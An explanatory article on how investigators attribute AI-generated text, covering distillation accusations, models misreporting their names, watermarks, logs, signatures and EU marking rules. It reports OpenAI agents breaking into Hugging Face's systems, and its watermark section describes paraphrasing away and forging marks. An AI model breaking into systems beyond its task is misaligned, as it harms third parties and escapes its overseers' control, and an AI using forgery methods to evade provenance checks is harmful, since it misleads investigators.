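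Anthropic presents no text written by the accused developers' models. Its records could show that a developer collected Claude's answers, but more evidence is needed to show that the developer trained a model on them. A stylistic resemblance, such as the one Desai and colleagues found between Kimi K3 and Claude, would support the claim of training, although a model can also pick up Claude's style from text on the web. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders can't check its conclusions because it has not published the records. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

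### What a model calls itself

Asking a model for its name is an unreliable test because many models sometimes give the wrong one. *Some models don’t identify with their official name* reports a survey in which 102 models each received 56 requests, such as "What is your name?" in English and Chinese. In the results, 38 models identified themselves as another model at least once (the introduction gives 36). DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale did so 77% of the time and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 39% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 called itself ChatGPT in reply to one Chinese prompt and said that DeepSeek had developed it in reply to another.

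The figure of 38 makes the problem look more frequent than it is for most models. A model that gives a wrong name in only 2% of its answers has about a 68% chance of doing so at least once in 56 answers. But an investigator who sees only one answer doesn't know whether the name in it is wrong.

If a model's training doesn't firmly establish a name, the model may use the name of the assistant mentioned most in its training data. A commenter on the survey notes that some models trained on data from before 2022 called themselves Siri or Alexa. A wrong name therefore doesn't prove that the developer trained the model on answers from another company's model, though experiments show that such training can lead a model to adopt the other model's name.

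The operator can also use a system prompt to change the name a model gives. When Cai and colleagues told three models from other developers that they were Meta's Llama, the models identified themselves correctly far less often. Even without such instructions, models seldom identified their exact version correctly. They answered direct questions about their size or quantisation correctly less than 5% of the time.

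In a published article, a phrase such as "as an AI developed by OpenAI" is weaker evidence still, because anybody can type it.

### Which records led OpenAI to its own agents?

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI identified the agents as its own from an internal alert and matching credentials. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that an OpenAI monitoring tool raised the alert on 19 July, about unusual API calls related to identity. While investigating a breach of its own systems, OpenAI found credentials for Hugging Face. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to revoke them and learned that they had already been revoked. OpenAI then realised that the two incidents were the same, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

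### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a provider adds to a model's text. In a common scheme, published by Kirchenbauer and colleagues in 2023, the software uses a secret key and the previous token to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, then slightly raises the scores of the green ones before sampling each new token. Readers don't notice the change, but anyone with the key can detect it by counting the green tokens.

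Suppose the two parts are equal, so that about 100 tokens in an ordinary 200-token text would be green. If 140 are green, the chance of a count at least that high without the watermark is less than one in 100 million. This is strong evidence because another model can't reproduce the pattern just by copying the style. However, the pattern identifies the holder of the key rather than a particular model, and a provider may use the same key for several models. The watermark is also weak in passages where the next token is almost certain, such as a quotation, because a small change in the scores rarely changes which token is chosen.

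Paraphrasing weakens a watermark by replacing the tokens that carry it. If only a quarter of the pattern in the 200-token text survives, about 110 tokens will be green, and an unmarked text has roughly a 9% chance of containing at least that many. In a 2,000-token text, a quarter of the pattern would still be clear, because about 1,100 tokens would be green, compared with about 1,000 expected in an unmarked text. People who run an open model on their own computers can turn the watermark off.

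Somebody could also forge a watermark. If the key leaks, an attacker can write a text with many green tokens. Without the key, they might collect enough of the model's answers to work out which tokens the watermark makes more common after which others. A simpler method is to take a genuine marked text and change a name, a number or the word "not". Almost all of the pattern remains, so the detector still attributes the altered text to the provider.

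### Logs, signatures and secure hardware

A provider's logs can include every prompt and answer, with the time and the account. If a long article appears in the logs word for word, a coincidence is practically impossible. The investigator must still read the prompt, because the user may have pasted in an existing article and asked for a copy. Logs can link a text to an account, which its style cannot do. But providers may delete their logs, privacy law may restrict access to them, and only the user could have a record of what an open model wrote on a private computer.

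A digital signature lets a provider certify that it produced a particular text. The provider calculates the signature with a private key, and anybody can check it with the matching public key. Changing one character of the text makes the signature invalid, and nobody can realistically forge one without the private key, so a valid signature is strong evidence of origin. However, a user can easily remove the signature by copying only the text, so its absence is very little evidence that the text came from somewhere else.

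A signature also doesn't guarantee that the provider named the right model. Cai and colleagues recommend trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that can certify which software and model parameters are running inside them. With 64 simultaneous requests, using one reduced a test server's tokens per second by less than 3%. The customer has to trust the hardware manufacturer instead of the provider, and somebody has to publish a reliable digital fingerprint of the genuine model for comparison.

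### The European marking duty

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable way, as far as technically feasible. The Act, adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for this requirement. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving providers of systems already on the market until February 2027 to comply, so the deadline for those systems depends on the transitional rule that legislators finally adopted.

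Cebrian and Telle write that the Act and a 2023 American executive order implicitly assume that somebody can identify which model produced a text. This overstates what Article 50 requires. The mark has to show that the content is artificial, but it doesn't have to name the model or the provider, so two companies could comply by using the same mark. President Trump revoked the American order in January 2025.

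### Accusing the wrong model, developer or person

An accurate test can still produce mostly false attributions if the model in question wrote few of the texts tested. Suppose a test recognises 95% of a model's texts and wrongly attributes 1% of other texts to it. If the model wrote 100 of 100,000 texts, the test will correctly attribute 95 texts to it and wrongly attribute 999 others, so only about 9% of the attributions will be right.

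Someone who wants to embarrass a company can also cause errors deliberately, by imitating its model's style or rewriting a text to match it. This possibility limits how strongly even a long text can count as evidence for one source.

Identifying the model correctly doesn't establish who is responsible. The developer of an open model may have no connection with the person who ran it, and a third party may have fine-tuned the model first. Cebrian and Telle mention a January 2024 robocall that imitated President Biden's voice and told New Hampshire voters to skip the primary. Independent analysts traced the voice to software from ElevenLabs, which said it could not comment on specific incidents. Cebrian and Telle take this as a hint that the company couldn't tell whether its software had produced the voice, but companies decline to comment for many reasons. In any case, the sound of the recording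 could not show which customer had made it.

When text spreads through social networks, investigators may also mistake the last person to share it for its author. Account records can help them identify a person, but people share accounts, steal them and open them under false names. Anthropic describes one reseller that controlled more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed data collection with unrelated customers' requests. An investigator who found a harmful answer in one of those accounts would know which model wrote it, but could easily accuse the wrong customer.
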